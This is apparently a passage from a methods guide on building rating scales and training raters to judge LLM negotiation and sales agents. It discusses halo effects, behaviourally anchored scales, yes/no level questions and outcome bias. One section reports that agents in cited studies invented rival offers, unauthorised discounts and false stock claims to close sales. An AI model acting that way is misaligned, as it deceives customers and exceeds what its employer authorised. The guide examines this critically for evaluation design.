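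The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, an intraclass correlation of 0.82 and an average correlation of 0.82 between pairs of raters. The automated final score correlated with their ratings at 0.86 on average. Some of that correlation could have come from telling friendly customers from hostile ones, which is easy, so Su and colleagues recalculated it within each level of difficulty and still found an average of 0.83.

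The correlations of 0.79 to 0.86 in the table show that each automated score follows its human counterpart, but not that the four parts are different skills. If the raters and the automated judge had each given a dialogue roughly the same score on all four parts, all four correlations could still be about 0.8. Su and colleagues do not report the correlations among the four human scores, and the judge's instructions in their appendix require a single number.

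The final score also hides differences, as any weighted total does. Su and colleagues weight buying intention and selling performance equally because this agreed best with the raters' overall scores. The average correlation was 0.86 with equal weights, 0.80 when intention counted for 30% and 0.73 when it counted for 70%. These figures reflect how eight raters combined the two measures, and a company that cares only about closed sales might reasonably choose other weights.

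A customer's clear intention to buy scores 10 points, and no intention of buying still scores 6. Suppose one customer arrives determined to buy and the agent contributes little, which scores 10 for the customer's intention and 2 for the agent's selling. Another agent sells fairly well to a customer who finally declines, which scores 6 for each. Both conversations average 6, so the two separate scores should be published with the average.

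### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences every score. A rater who finds a seller charming may give her high marks for eliciting information, even though she asked very little. Her scores on four different scales may then all reflect that one impression.

High correlations between dimensions are the usual warning sign, but they are ambiguous. In Kwon and colleagues' published averages for seven models and the human reference, coherence and strategy correlate at about 0.95 in one task and 0.94 in the other. Halo could cause this, but some models may also be better at both. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a review of research on ratings, found real and illusory halo so hard to separate that it proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as measures in applied research.

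A more informative check needs two raters per dialogue. The researcher correlates rater A's scores for eliciting information with A's own scores for resolving objections, and then with rater B's. If the two skills really go together, both correlations will be high. If the first correlation is 0.7 and the second only 0.4, the difference probably comes from A's general impression of each dialogue. SalesLLM's study had enough raters per dialogue for this check.

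Another method subtracts from each score the part predicted by the rater's severity and the work's overall quality, then correlates the remainders across traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this method to essay scores. Before the adjustment, the trained human raters' scores for different traits correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. After it, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis included only the human raters and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included automated judges. Such figures are comparable only within one analysis, because the same raters' scores can show almost no halo or a lot of it depending on which other raters are included.

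Neither method can detect a halo effect that all the raters share, such as one caused by a preference for visible technique. To detect one, researchers need test dialogues that are strong on one dimension and weak on another. In *Correlational Bias in Observer Ratings* (1976), 50 people rated fictitious characters whose traits the experimenters had paired so that the true correlation was positive, zero or negative. The raters' beliefs about which traits usually go together shifted their ratings, whatever the true correlation was.

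A designer can do the same for strategy by writing one dialogue in which an eloquent seller misreads the buyer and another in which a plain-spoken seller reads the buyer perfectly. If raters give the eloquent seller the higher score for modelling the partner, that scale is measuring eloquence.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, use the same idea to test automated judges. They separate texts of similar quality on all dimensions from texts whose quality on the dimension being scored differs from the rest, then check whether the judge's scores correlate equally well with human scores in both groups. For the factual consistency of news summaries, the correlation differed between the groups by 12 to 22 points, depending on the model. The difference was only 5 or 6 points for a method that checks summaries fact by fact.

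Scoring one dimension at a time helps keep the scores distinct. When Sunkavalli asked automated judges for each essay score in a separate request, the typical correlation between scores after the adjustment fell from 0.31 to 0.16. People can also rate a whole batch of dialogues on one dimension before starting the next, but they have to reread every dialogue each time. The extra reading is a good reason to use few scales and to merge any two that raters can't tell apart even on the test dialogues.

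### Rating a reply, a dialogue or an agent

The unit of rating is whatever receives one score, such as a single reply in Kwon and colleagues' study or a whole dialogue in SalesLLM. Single replies suit questions about tactics and what the agent has understood. For example, *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agent* (2025) scores whether a seller agent recognises the buyer's intent at each turn, a question with a checkable answer.

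Raters still need the earlier turns to judge a reply. In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, a model says it understands that the partner wants one of each item, then repeats an offer the partner has just refused. The reply looks considerate to a rater who hasn't seen the earlier turns.

Raters can score planning and adapting only over several turns, not by averaging the scores of single replies. Cosentino and colleagues describe a buyer and a seller who each propose a sensible exchange, but the two packages interfere with each other. A rater could give each turn a 4 even though the negotiation as a whole deserves a 2.

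Claims about an agent should rest on many dialogues with different partners. Ten rated replies from one conversation are much weaker evidence than one reply from each of ten conversations, because replies in the same conversation share a partner, a scenario and often the effects of a single early mistake. The researcher should decide what raters will score, such as single replies or whole dialogues, before writing the level descriptions, since a rater can't apply "changes approach when the partner resists" to an opening line.

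### Whether deception counts as skill

Some moves that make a sale more likely are dishonest. According to *LLM Rationalis?*, some models invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. Su and colleagues saw sales agents promise discounts that were not in their instructions. In one of their sample dialogues, which scored 8.5 out of 10, the agent tells a runner "We have your size in stock", although the runner has not mentioned a size. Su and colleagues call the agent's invented details "beneficial hallucinations" because they help close the deal.

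A single strategy scale doesn't work well when agents can lie. If raters deduct points for lying, an honest but clumsy agent and a brilliant but dishonest one can both get a 3. If raters ignore the lying, an agent trained on the scores will learn to lie whenever it works. It is better to add a separate legitimacy score for whether the agent used acceptable means, so that the strategy score measures how well those means worked.

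The rubric has to define what counts as a breach. Bargainers normally keep their limits to themselves, and few people would call that deceit. Claiming to have a rival buyer who doesn't exist is different, because it is a false statement of fact that the partner may act on. An unauthorised discount wrongs the agent's employer rather than the customer, so it should be a separate item. SOTOPIA's scale for social rules could cover some of these cases, but it combines them with every other breach of norms or law.

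Raters also need facts that the dialogue doesn't contain. For example, Ava said that another buyer was interested at $550, but raters can't tell from the dialogue whether this was true.

If the purpose is to assess risk, deception should count towards the strategy score, because the assessor wants to know what the agent could get people to do if it, or someone directing it, ignored the rules. A scale that marks down lies would give a low score to an agent that lies convincingly, making it look harmless. With separate scores for strategy and legitimacy, the same agent would score high on the first and low on the second.

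In practice, raters who know a claim is false may find it unconvincing and mark it down anyway. They should therefore be asked how the reply would affect someone who knows only what the partner knows. They should answer this for all the dialogues before they see the facts they need for the legitimacy score.

When ratings are used to choose an agent for real customers, there should be a minimum score for legitimacy. An agent that scores 9 for strategy and 3 for legitimacy has the same average as one that scores 6 for both, but a company that requires at least 5 for legitimacy would reject the first.

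## Writing the description of each level

After choosing the dimensions and the unit of rating, the designer has to write a description for each score. The quickest way is to invent five sentences that run from excellent to poor. Staff appraisal and language testing both have slower methods that start from real performances.

### Behaviourally anchored rating scales

In 1963, Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall published a method for building scales that have an example of real behaviour beside each score. Psychologists now call these behaviourally anchored rating scales, or BARS. To build one for sellers, a designer would take five steps:

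1. People who know the work collect incidents, which are short accounts of something a seller did well or badly.
2. They sort the incidents into groups and write a definition of each group. The groups become the dimensions.
3. A second group of experts receives the definitions and the shuffled incidents, and sorts them again. The designer discards any incident that too few of these experts put back in its original group. The cut-off is often between 50% and 75%.
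4. Experts rate how effective the behaviour in each remaining incident is, usually on a scale of five to nine points. The designer discards incidents on which their ratings vary widely, for example those with a standard deviation of 1.5 or more.
5. The designer places each surviving incident on the scale at its average rating.

A case study from Feng and colleagues shows the kind of ambiguous incident that the second sorting can catch. Noah is selling bedroom furniture. When the buyer asks about its condition, he admits that the dresser is missing a handle and adds that he still has the handle. One expert might file this under honesty and another under dealing with objections. If half the experts choose each, the incident is a poor example of either dimension, however good the reply was.

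In the fourth step, the designer removes incidents whose value depends on something the account leaves out. Suppose eight experts rate two incidents from item tracker sales on a scale of 1 to 7. In the first, the seller asks when the buyer needs the tracker before naming a price. The ratings are 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 and 7, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the designer keeps the incident. In the second, the seller mentions another interested buyer. The ratings are 2, 7, 3, 7, 6, 2, 7 and 6, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.3, so the designer removes it. The experts reasonably disagree because this move hurries some buyers and annoys others. The designer could keep the second incident by adding context, such as that the buyer had already found the same tracker elsewhere for $15.

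Later reviews found that this work brings less benefit than one might expect. In 1975, Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis concluded that the main strength of BARS may lie in the dimensions the process produces, more than in the examples beside the numbers. That review and a 1981 one by Kingstrom and Bass found that ratings on these scales could still be unreliable or too lenient, and that raters could fail to distinguish the dimensions. A designer with little time should therefore focus more on the first three steps than on the exact position of each example.

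BARS also can't remove a bias that all the experts share. Both rounds of discarding keep the incidents on which experts agree, so if they all admire a fair-sounding compromise at $17.50, it will rank high on the scale even if it usually loses money. It helps to collect incidents from sales with known prices, with equal numbers from good and bad results. The collection should include sellers who did well without doing anything memorable, because experts asked to recall skilful moves will probably leave them out.

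### Yes/no questions between levels

With an ordinary scale, the rater must match a performance to one of several descriptions, which is awkward when a reply fits half of level 4 and half of level 2. Upshur and Turner (1995), in *Constructing rating scales for second language tests*, instead proposed an ordered set of yes/no questions, each about a boundary between levels. Their first two scales were for a test in which language learners retell a story.

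In *Systematic effects in the rating of second-language speaking ability*, Upshur and Turner (1999) explain how to find the questions. Twelve primary-school teachers near Montreal made scales for two tests of spoken English. In one test, children retold the story of a short video, and in the other they recorded a spoken letter to an exchange student. For each test, a team of six teachers and a researcher worked with 12 sample recordings. Each teacher first divided the recordings into a better half and a poorer half. The team then settled any disagreements, looked for a feature that separated the two halves and wrote it as a yes/no question. By repeating this within each half, both teams arrived at five questions and six levels. A rater starts with the middle question and reaches a score after two or three answers.

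The two teams wrote very different middle questions. The video team asked whether the child told "a coherent story with all three story elements without long pauses", while the letter team asked whether the child used at least two sentence patterns, with expansions. Upshur and Turner suggest that the questions differed because the teachers knew the story in the video and could check whether a child had told it. They couldn't know what a child had meant to put in a letter, so they judged the range of grammar instead. Raters who judge a negotiation without knowing the seller's goal are in a similar position, and they may count tactics instead.

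A team could use this method on 12 replies to Donovan's $14 offer for the tracker. If the members divide the replies by final price rather than by impression, they have to find something that the more profitable replies have in common, instead of writing questions that reflect whatever impressed them. Some buyers are more generous than others, so the team should try every reply on the same set of buyers.

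The method has several drawbacks. The questions suit only the task they came from, and Upshur and Turner are sceptical of any scale said to fit all tasks. One performance can also score higher than another despite lacking a good quality that the other has, because the rater never reaches the question about that quality. People who help write a scale may also apply it more strictly than others do. The six teachers who wrote the letter scale were the six harshest of the 12 raters who used it, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 times.

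### Do yes/no questions improve agreement?

The best comparison of the two formats mildly favours yes/no questions. Hirai and Koizumi (2013), in *Validation of Empirically Derived Rating Scales for a Story Retelling Speaking Test*, wrote nearly the same criteria both as a chain of yes/no questions and as ordinary levels from 1 to 5. Nine trained raters used both formats to score Japanese university students who retold stories in English. On communicative efficiency, which covers fluency and content, two raters gave the same score to 66.2% of performances with the questions and to 50.0% with the levels.

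Those percentages correspond to 53 of the 80 performances that two raters scored with the questions and 28 of the 56 that two raters scored with the levels. The difference is about 1.9 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Five of the seven raters who answered a questionnaire found the ordinary levels easier to use, and one liked being able to see the whole scale at once. Hirai and Koizumi suspect that seeing every level at once also made raters waver between them.

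Jeong (2019), in *Writing scale effects on raters*, got the opposite result for agreement. Four raters scored 20 short essays without training, using both yes/no questions and an ordinary scale. With the yes/no questions, ten essays took about 27 minutes instead of 30, and the raters differed less in how harsh they were. But they gave identical scores only 37.3% of the time, compared with 44% for the ordinary scale. The paper's discussion reports the reverse by giving 46.2% and 41.2% as the overall figures, when these are the figures for the two expert raters.

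Neither format worked well in Jeong's study. With the ordinary scale, 87% of scores were a 2 or a 3 out of 4. Two people who drew scores at random from that distribution would match at least 39% of the time, and the equivalent figure for the yes/no questions is at least 34%. Rater agreement was only a few points better than chance in both formats, which is weak evidence about which format is better but stronger evidence that raters need training with either one.

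In a chain of questions, one wrong answer near the start can change the score a lot. In Hirai and Koizumi's first version, the opening question on communicative efficiency was whether the student told a coherent story with no long pauses. After a yes, the rater could choose only level 4 or 5, and 42% of performances received level 4. The revised version had more questions before level 4, and that share fell to 17%.

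Yes/no questions are worth trying when many dialogues share one task, like the tracker sale, because the questions can refer to the specific item and the seller's goal. They are less practical for SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios, many of which would need their own questions.

### How many levels to use

A scale should have as many levels as raters can reliably tell apart. The Montreal teachers settled on six because they could distinguish six groups of recordings. Designers more often pick five out of habit and then find that raters hardly use some of the levels. On Hirai and Koizumi's ordinary scale, only three of 248 performances got the top score for pronunciation. Hirai and Koizumi cite a guideline that each level needs at least ten ratings before its difficulty can be estimated reliably.

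A pilot study with 50 to 100 varied replies will show which levels cause problems. If raters can't explain how a 2 differs from a 3, the designer should merge the two levels. If nearly half the replies get a 4 and raters can name a difference among them, it makes sense to split that level.

Raters agree more often by chance when a scale has fewer levels, so better agreement is not in itself a reason to remove levels. Two raters who choose at random, with every level equally likely, agree 20% of the time on five levels and 50% on two.

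### Worked examples

An example can settle questions that a description leaves open, such as how much to deduct for a small fault. In *SOTOPIA-π*, a study that trained a small model on SOTOPIA's role-plays, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed raters sample scores with comments on whether each was reasonable. On the 0-to-10 believability scale, the researchers approved an 8 for a mostly convincing character, although the conversation kept seeming about to end and her partner repeated a line once. They rejected a 1 for a single repeated line. They also rejected a 3 for a school principal who behaved out of character, because raters should deduct at most 4 points for a lapse in logic.

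The instructions also include a whole dialogue with a score and a reason for each of the seven dimensions. In it, a man persuades a friend to watch a comedy by giving reasons and offering to buy him a bubble tea. The man gets 9 for goal completion and −1 for financial benefit because he offered to pay for the tea.

Examples can also narrow what raters recognise as good. A rater who has seen reasons and a gift earn a 9 may look for reasons and gifts, and may hesitate to give a 9 to someone who gets his way just by asking. The tactics in brackets at the top of SAVOIR's scale carry the same risk. Raters may undervalue a seller who asks what the buyer needs the tracker for, because she is not using anchoring, framing or timing, even though the answer could be worth several dollars to her.

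One way to reduce this risk is to give two very different examples for each level, one plain and one elaborate. Another is to show the same tactic at two levels. A seller's mention of a rival buyer could illustrate a high score if the buyer then raises his offer, and a low score if he wishes the seller luck and leaves. Raters who have seen both examples can't score a reply just by recognising the tactic.

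### Common faults in wording

Most of the faults in this table occur in SAVOIR's scale, but they are easy to make in any rubric.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two criteria in one level | A level for replies that have no strategy and also do harm | Score the two separately, or say which one decides when they conflict |
| Criteria that change between levels | Execution earns a 4, but the number of tactics earns a 5 | Ask the same questions at every level |
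| Counts of tactics | "multiple tactical elements" | Ask what the reply changed for the partner |
| Vague words | "expert-level", "basic" | Describe something the rater can point to in the dialogue |
| No place for a plain reply that works | "I can do $18" can't earn a 5 | Give a plain reply as one of the examples for the top level |
| Credit for doing very little | A seller who never names a price never makes a bad concession | State the least that a reply must do to earn each score |

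Yes/no scales also change the criterion from level to level, but they avoid much of the confusion because the rater answers one question at a time. Their scores are still only ordinal, since the step from 3 to 4 may involve quite different skills from the step from 4 to 5.

Vague words can shift a whole set of scores. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, a study of performance ratings, found that the usual labels were more negative than people believed, which tended to push ratings towards the top of the scale. On SAVOIR's scale, a 2 means "minimal strategic thinking", which sounds like a serious criticism, so raters may have given a 3 to replies that were merely below average. This would inflate both agents' scores, probably the weaker agent's more.

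Hirai and Koizumi found that their own grammar scale had the last fault listed in the table. Students who said very little made few mistakes and so got high scores. The revised scale gave the lowest score to anyone who produced only a few sentences. They also found that raters needed help with the phrase "prominent prosodic errors", which refers to faults of stress and intonation, so they added word stress as an example. The share of performances at level 4 for pronunciation then fell from 43% to 17%. They had also changed other wording and trained the raters on the new version, so the added example may explain only part of the fall.

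A sorting task can reveal such faults with little effort before anyone rates a dialogue. Berger (2016), in *Rating scales for assessing academic speaking*, had university teachers sort the level descriptions of two speaking scales into order of proficiency. A designer can do the same by printing each description on a card without its number. If several people put SAVOIR's level 4, with its "effective execution", above the level with several tactics, the scale does not describe a progression that they recognise.

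### A rewritten scale for the tracker sale

The scale below illustrates these repairs. Nobody has tested it, and it would need a trial before anyone relied on its scores.

Raters read Donovan's $14 offer, the seller's reply and Donovan's next message. They know that the seller is asking $20 and wants more than $17.30. For this example, Donovan has also mentioned that he needs the tracker for a flight on Friday. The raters answer three questions:

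- **Effect on the partner's position:** Did Donovan raise his offer by more than the seller cut the price, by the same amount or by less? If he accepts a price, he has raised his offer to that price. If he leaves, the answer is "by less".
- **Response to the partner:** Did the reply deal with Donovan's latest point, that $20 is too much?
- **Use of information:** Did the reply take account of what the seller knows? It need not mention the flight, but it fails if it overlooks the flight in a way that matters.

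| Score | Effect on Donovan's position | Response and use of information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | He moves further than the seller | Yes to both questions |
| 4 | He moves further than the seller | No to at least one |
| 3 | They move equally far, or neither moves | Any answers |
| 2 | He moves less than the seller, or leaves | Yes to both questions |
| 1 | He moves less than the seller, or leaves | No to at least one |

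The first question compares how far each side moved because the seller can give up too much to get a higher offer. At the start, the midpoint between $20 and $14 is $17, which is 30 cents below the seller's goal. If the seller cuts the price by $2.50 and Donovan adds $1, the midpoint falls to $16.25. Donovan has made a concession, but the seller is now worse off if they split the difference.

Three invented replies show how the scale works.

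- **Plain:** The seller says, "I can do $18." Donovan offers $17.50 and says he can collect the tracker tonight.
- **Mixed:** The seller says that the tracker has been very reliable and offers to deliver it tomorrow for $19, in time for the flight. Donovan thanks him but offers only $15.
- **Tactic-heavy:** The seller compliments Donovan on his research, points out that a new tracker costs $25 and mentions another interested buyer. He then offers a special price of $17.50, for today only, and promises to keep the tracker for Donovan until Saturday. Donovan says that he flies on Friday and might pay $15.

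| Reply | Seller's cut | Donovan's rise | New midpoint | Rewritten scale | SAVOIR's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $2.00 | $3.50 | $17.75 | 5 | 3 |
| Mixed | $1.00 | $1.00 | $17.00 | 3 | 4 |
| Tactic-heavy | $2.50 | $1.00 | $16.25 | 1 | 5 |

The two scales rank the replies in opposite order. The tactic-heavy reply gets a 5 on SAVOIR's scale for its anchor, flattering frame and deadline. On the rewritten scale it gets a 1, because the seller gave up more than he gained and forgot about the flight. The plain reply gets the top score on the rewritten scale without using any of the tactics listed in SAVOIR's level 5.

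The SAVOIR scores in the table are those expected from raters who read each level separately and see only the seller's reply. A more generous rater could give the plain reply a 4, which would tie it with the mixed one. A rater who expects a reply scored 5 to be effective as well, and who notices the mistake about Saturday, might give the tactic-heavy reply a 3. The orders would then be much closer.

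Donovan's answers were invented to show how the two scales differ, so they are not evidence that plain replies sell better. The main weakness of the rewritten scale is that a reply's score depends on how the buyer responds. If Donovan had offered $15 in response to "I can do $18", the same reply would have scored 2 instead of 5. SalesLLM has the same weakness because it credits only what the customer says or does. A fairer test would try each reply on several buyers, or use several rollouts with one buyer, and take the median score.

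Raters using the scale also look only one message ahead, so planning still needs a separate score for the whole dialogue. A seller who keeps the price the same and asks why Donovan wants the tracker will usually get a 3, however useful the answer proves later.

A trial might reveal smaller problems too. If the seller stays at $20 and Donovan raises his offer from $14 to $14.10, he has moved further than the seller, so the reply can be rated 5 because of a 10-cent change. The designer could require a difference of at least 50 cents, but should first check how often such small changes occur in real dialogues.

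## Choosing and training raters, and deciding what they see

The right rater depends on the scale. Almost anyone can use the rewritten scale for the tracker sale, because it requires comparing two price changes and noticing that a Saturday collection is useless to a buyer who flies on Friday. A scale that requires predicting how a buyer will react to a deadline is harder to use, and experience of selling may help.

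### Who can judge what

| Rater | Well placed to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation or sales professional | Whether a concession was too large or a threat believable | May prefer the techniques they were taught |
| AI researcher | Faults typical of language models, such as repeating a refused offer | May recognise a system and have hopes for it |
| Crowdworker | Visible facts, such as whether the seller asked a question | May not study a long rubric |
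| Conversation partner | Whether an argument changed their mind | Doesn't know the agent's goal and may not notice manipulation |

Professionals know things that a transcript leaves out, such as how fast second-hand goods sell at a given price. They also have firm ideas about good practice. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* that experienced assessors of medical staff may respond less to training, especially when it conflicts with their own idea of competence. A sales trainer who has taught anchoring for ten years may likewise keep rewarding it regardless of the rubric.

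The partner has information that no other rater has. Donovan could report that he would have paid $18.50, or that he never believed in the rival buyer. But a buyer who pays $19 and thinks he got a bargain may call the seller friendly rather than strategic, so it is better to ask partners what they would have accepted and what they believed than to ask them for a strategy score. If the partner is a language model, its explanation of why it agreed may be wrong, so a researcher should also rerun the conversation without the argument in question.

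*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of experts and crowdworkers. Three communication experts answered questions about 200 emotional support conversations, in which one person describes a problem and another responds. The experts agreed well on whether the reply gave practical advice (a kappa of 0.77) and whether it explored the other person's experiences (0.76), but much less on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29). Kumar and colleagues explain that intentions can't be observed in a transcript, so questions about them invite guesswork.

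Crowdworkers mostly had difficulty with different questions than experts did. The level of agreement among experts on a question correlated only weakly (0.17) with how closely crowdworkers matched the experts on it. Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence that people paid for small online tasks tend not to read complex guidelines.

Expertise doesn't help raters answer a question when the answer isn't in the text. Experts will probably agree more on "Did the seller set a deadline?" than on "Did the seller understand why the buyer hesitated?", although the second may matter more to the sale. A designer who keeps only the questions with high agreement will end up with a scale that measures visible tactics.

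### How SOTOPIA's researchers chose their raters

Crowdworkers can do careful work if researchers select and check them. For SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate a sample episode. They turned away workers whose scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own. Two members of the team also read the workers' written reasons. Only 43 of 235 workers (18%) became raters.

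Two of these workers rated each of 222 episodes and gave a reason for every score. Of these episodes, 42 involved at least one human player. In each batch, the researchers inspected the quarter of the ratings with the lowest agreement. Where the reasons didn't follow the guidelines, they had the episode rated again.

Written reasons help researchers tell a misread scale from a real difference of opinion. In one of the training examples, a rater gives Oliver −8 for social rules because he took more than his fair share when dividing some possessions. According to the comment, −10 is meant for a serious crime. Without the reason, the researchers could not have told whether the rater had misunderstood the scale or had seen Oliver do something much worse.

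Selecting raters who match the researchers is more troubling, because it raises agreement whether or not the researchers are right. If the researchers give Benjamin's $17.50 compromise a 5 and "I can do $18" a 2, a worker with years of experience on Craigslist who scores them the other way round will fail the test. The remaining raters will agree with one another partly because the researchers have removed raters who scored differently.

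A safer test would use questions with checkable answers, such as which side moved further on price or whether the seller forgot the flight. On matters of judgement, researchers could reject workers whose reasons contradict the transcript but keep those who only disagree. They could also pay a dozen rejected workers to rate a sample of dialogues. If their scores predict final prices as well as those of the accepted workers, the test is rejecting people for their opinions rather than their errors.

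### Calibration

Calibration is practice in applying a shared standard. Each rater starts by scoring the same 15 or 20 dialogues alone, so that nobody copies a confident colleague. The group then discusses the dialogues with the widest spread of scores, and each rater points to the words in the dialogue and the level description that support their score.

Suppose one rater gives Benjamin's offer a 4 and another gives it a 2. If the second rater had forgotten that his goal was $17.30, she can correct her score. If both have the facts right and the description fits either score, the designer has to rewrite the description. The raters then score a new set independently and repeat the process until their agreement stops improving.

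The results should exclude the practice dialogues, because the raters have already discussed them and reached agreement. Scores given before the discussion are still worth keeping, since they show how well the rubric works for people who have only read it.

*From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) reports higher agreement after calibration, though its raters did not score strategy. The study tested activation steering, which changes a model's replies by adding a vector to its internal activations. Three raters scored the replies for content, fit with the conversation, emotional tone and naturalness. The average intraclass correlation was 0.774 on 75 practice replies and 0.883 on 200 in the main round. Both figures apply to the combined scores of three raters, so a single rater would be less reliable.

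The rise is weak evidence that calibration helped. The practice replies came from negotiations and the 200 later ones from emotional conversations, which may have been easier to score. The 200 negotiation replies in the final round, where the figure was 0.911, are a closer match to the practice replies, but they were also new, and no untrained group scored them for comparison. Two of the raters had also checked their practice scores against the third rater's, so part of the rise may come from those two learning to score like the third.

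In the practice round, the raters disagreed systematically about whether replies were plausible, so Chebrolu and colleagues left the questions about plausibility out of the final scores.

### Frame-of-reference training

Since the 1980s, personnel psychologists have studied a more structured form of calibration called frame-of-reference training. A trainer explains each dimension and describes behaviour at different levels. Trainees then rate a practice performance, and the trainer tells them which score it should have received and why. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined the results of many studies and found that this training makes ratings more accurate, though some measures of accuracy improve more than others.

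Frame-of-reference training may help most with poor performances. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) pooled four studies in which 471 students watched one strong and one weak manager talk to a subordinate. Students who had 45 minutes of the training scored the strong manager much as the other students did, but they scored the weak manager lower on five of six scales. Because the studies used only one weak manager, the difference could have come from something peculiar to that video, but it suggests that a practice set for strategy ratings should include fluent replies that lose money.

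McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts of the method separately. Teaching the standards made raters agree more but no more accurate than a control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Explaining at length what counts as strategic could therefore make raters agree more without making them more accurate.

Evidence on rater training from other fields is mixed. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of how doctors in training teach, rater training raised the intraclass correlation from 0.04 to 0.64. *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* reports that raters of spoken English ranked speakers more consistently after training, but differed more in how harsh they were.

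Thampy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies on training examiners for practical medical exams. Some found modest gains, while others found little change or only stricter marking. In a 1980 study, 18 examiners scored the same videos twice, two months apart. Up to two and a half hours of training in between did not significantly improve their agreement. Where training helped, the benefit seemed clearest for borderline performances.

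"Accuracy" in this research usually means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on, so the training can also pass on the experts' mistakes. For negotiation, a researcher could give the target scores a firmer basis by trying each practice reply on 20 simulated buyers and assigning high scores to replies that usually improve the seller's position. Raters trained with this feedback would at least learn what works on those buyers.

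Raters can keep getting feedback after training. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, points out that exam markers rarely get immediate feedback because it takes too much effort to prepare, and proposes a way to generate it automatically. In a rating study, the designer could mix a few dialogues with known target scores into the main set and show raters the target score after they rate each one. Those dialogues would have to be left out of the results, like the practice set.

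### What to show the raters

Raters need enough information to judge the agent's choice, but facts the agent couldn't have known can make a sensible choice look foolish. One solution is to have raters score each dialogue twice, with more information the second time.

| Information | First pass | Second pass | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's private goal | Show | Show | A sale at $17.50 is a success only for a seller who wants less than that |
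| The partner's limit | Hide | Show | The agent had to act without knowing it |
| The model's name | Hide | Hide | A famous name can raise or lower the score |
| The ending | Hide | Show | It is evidence of effect, but it biases judgements of skill |

Zhou and colleagues reminded SOTOPIA's raters, who could see both agents' goals, that each agent had only partial knowledge of the other. The reminder is sensible, but raters must then ignore something they have just read. If a rater knows that Donovan would have paid $19, an offer of $17.50 looks like a blunder, even if Donovan had given no sign that he would go higher. The SalesLLM study avoided this problem by showing raters only the transcript and the seller's goal.

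Removing the model's name may not hide which model wrote a reply, because models' replies differ in length, layout and phrasing. Researchers can standardise the layout but shouldn't shorten the replies, since the wording is part of what they are testing. At the end of the study, they can ask raters to guess which agent wrote each reply. If the guesses are much better than chance, the raters were not really blind.

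Raters also need to know exactly which reply they are scoring. In Chebrolu and colleagues' study of emotional conversations, two raters had an average kappa of 0.76 on single-turn items and 0.64 on longer ones, a difference the researchers attribute to uncertainty about which turn to judge. Highlighting the reply would remove at least that source of disagreement.

### Outcome bias

People rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, although 8% of patients die from it. The doctor had the same information in both versions of the case, but the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded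 and −0.05 when the man died.

Another experiment used gambles, so that raters could not suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did. A man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his choice an average of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he turned it down. When he took the certain $200, raters gave his choice an average of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

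In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed this bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most of them thought outcomes should count, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, but the gap was still 0.75 among the 44 who thought outcomes should not count.

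A rater who knows how a sale ended will probably make the same mistake. Benjamin's compromise may look shrewd if Donovan accepts $17.50, but weak if he offers $15.75 instead.

But Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence when the decision maker may have known something that the judge doesn't, or when the outcome shows what is likely to happen in similar cases. Both can apply to negotiation. Raters don't know the odds that a buyer will accept $17.50, for example, and a refusal is some evidence that the odds were low. Hiding the ending keeps the result from biasing the judgement of skill, but it also removes the best evidence that a clever-sounding reply annoyed the buyer.

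### Scoring before and after the ending

In the first pass of a two-pass design, the rater reads the dialogue up to and including the highlighted reply, scores the reply's skill and predicts the result, such as the final price. The program then locks these answers. In the second pass, the rater reads the rest of the conversation, scores the reply's effect and may give a revised skill score, which the program stores separately from the first.

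On the rewritten scale for the tracker sale, raters could use the first pass to answer the questions about Donovan's latest point and the use of information. They would have to leave the question about how far each side moved until the second pass, because it depends on Donovan's answer. The prediction is also useful, because a rater who praises a reply but expects it to fail is probably rewarding style.

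Raters should finish the first pass for every dialogue before they start the second. Otherwise, a rater who has seen three compromises fail will mark down the fourth before seeing how it ends. That compromises often fail may be a useful lesson about selling, but raters should all learn it in training, from the same examples.

When raters score a whole dialogue, their first pass can stop just before the final acceptance or refusal. This works less well when the result is already obvious by then. A second pass also gives raters more to read, so a large study might use two passes for a sample of dialogues and a single pass, without endings, for the rest.

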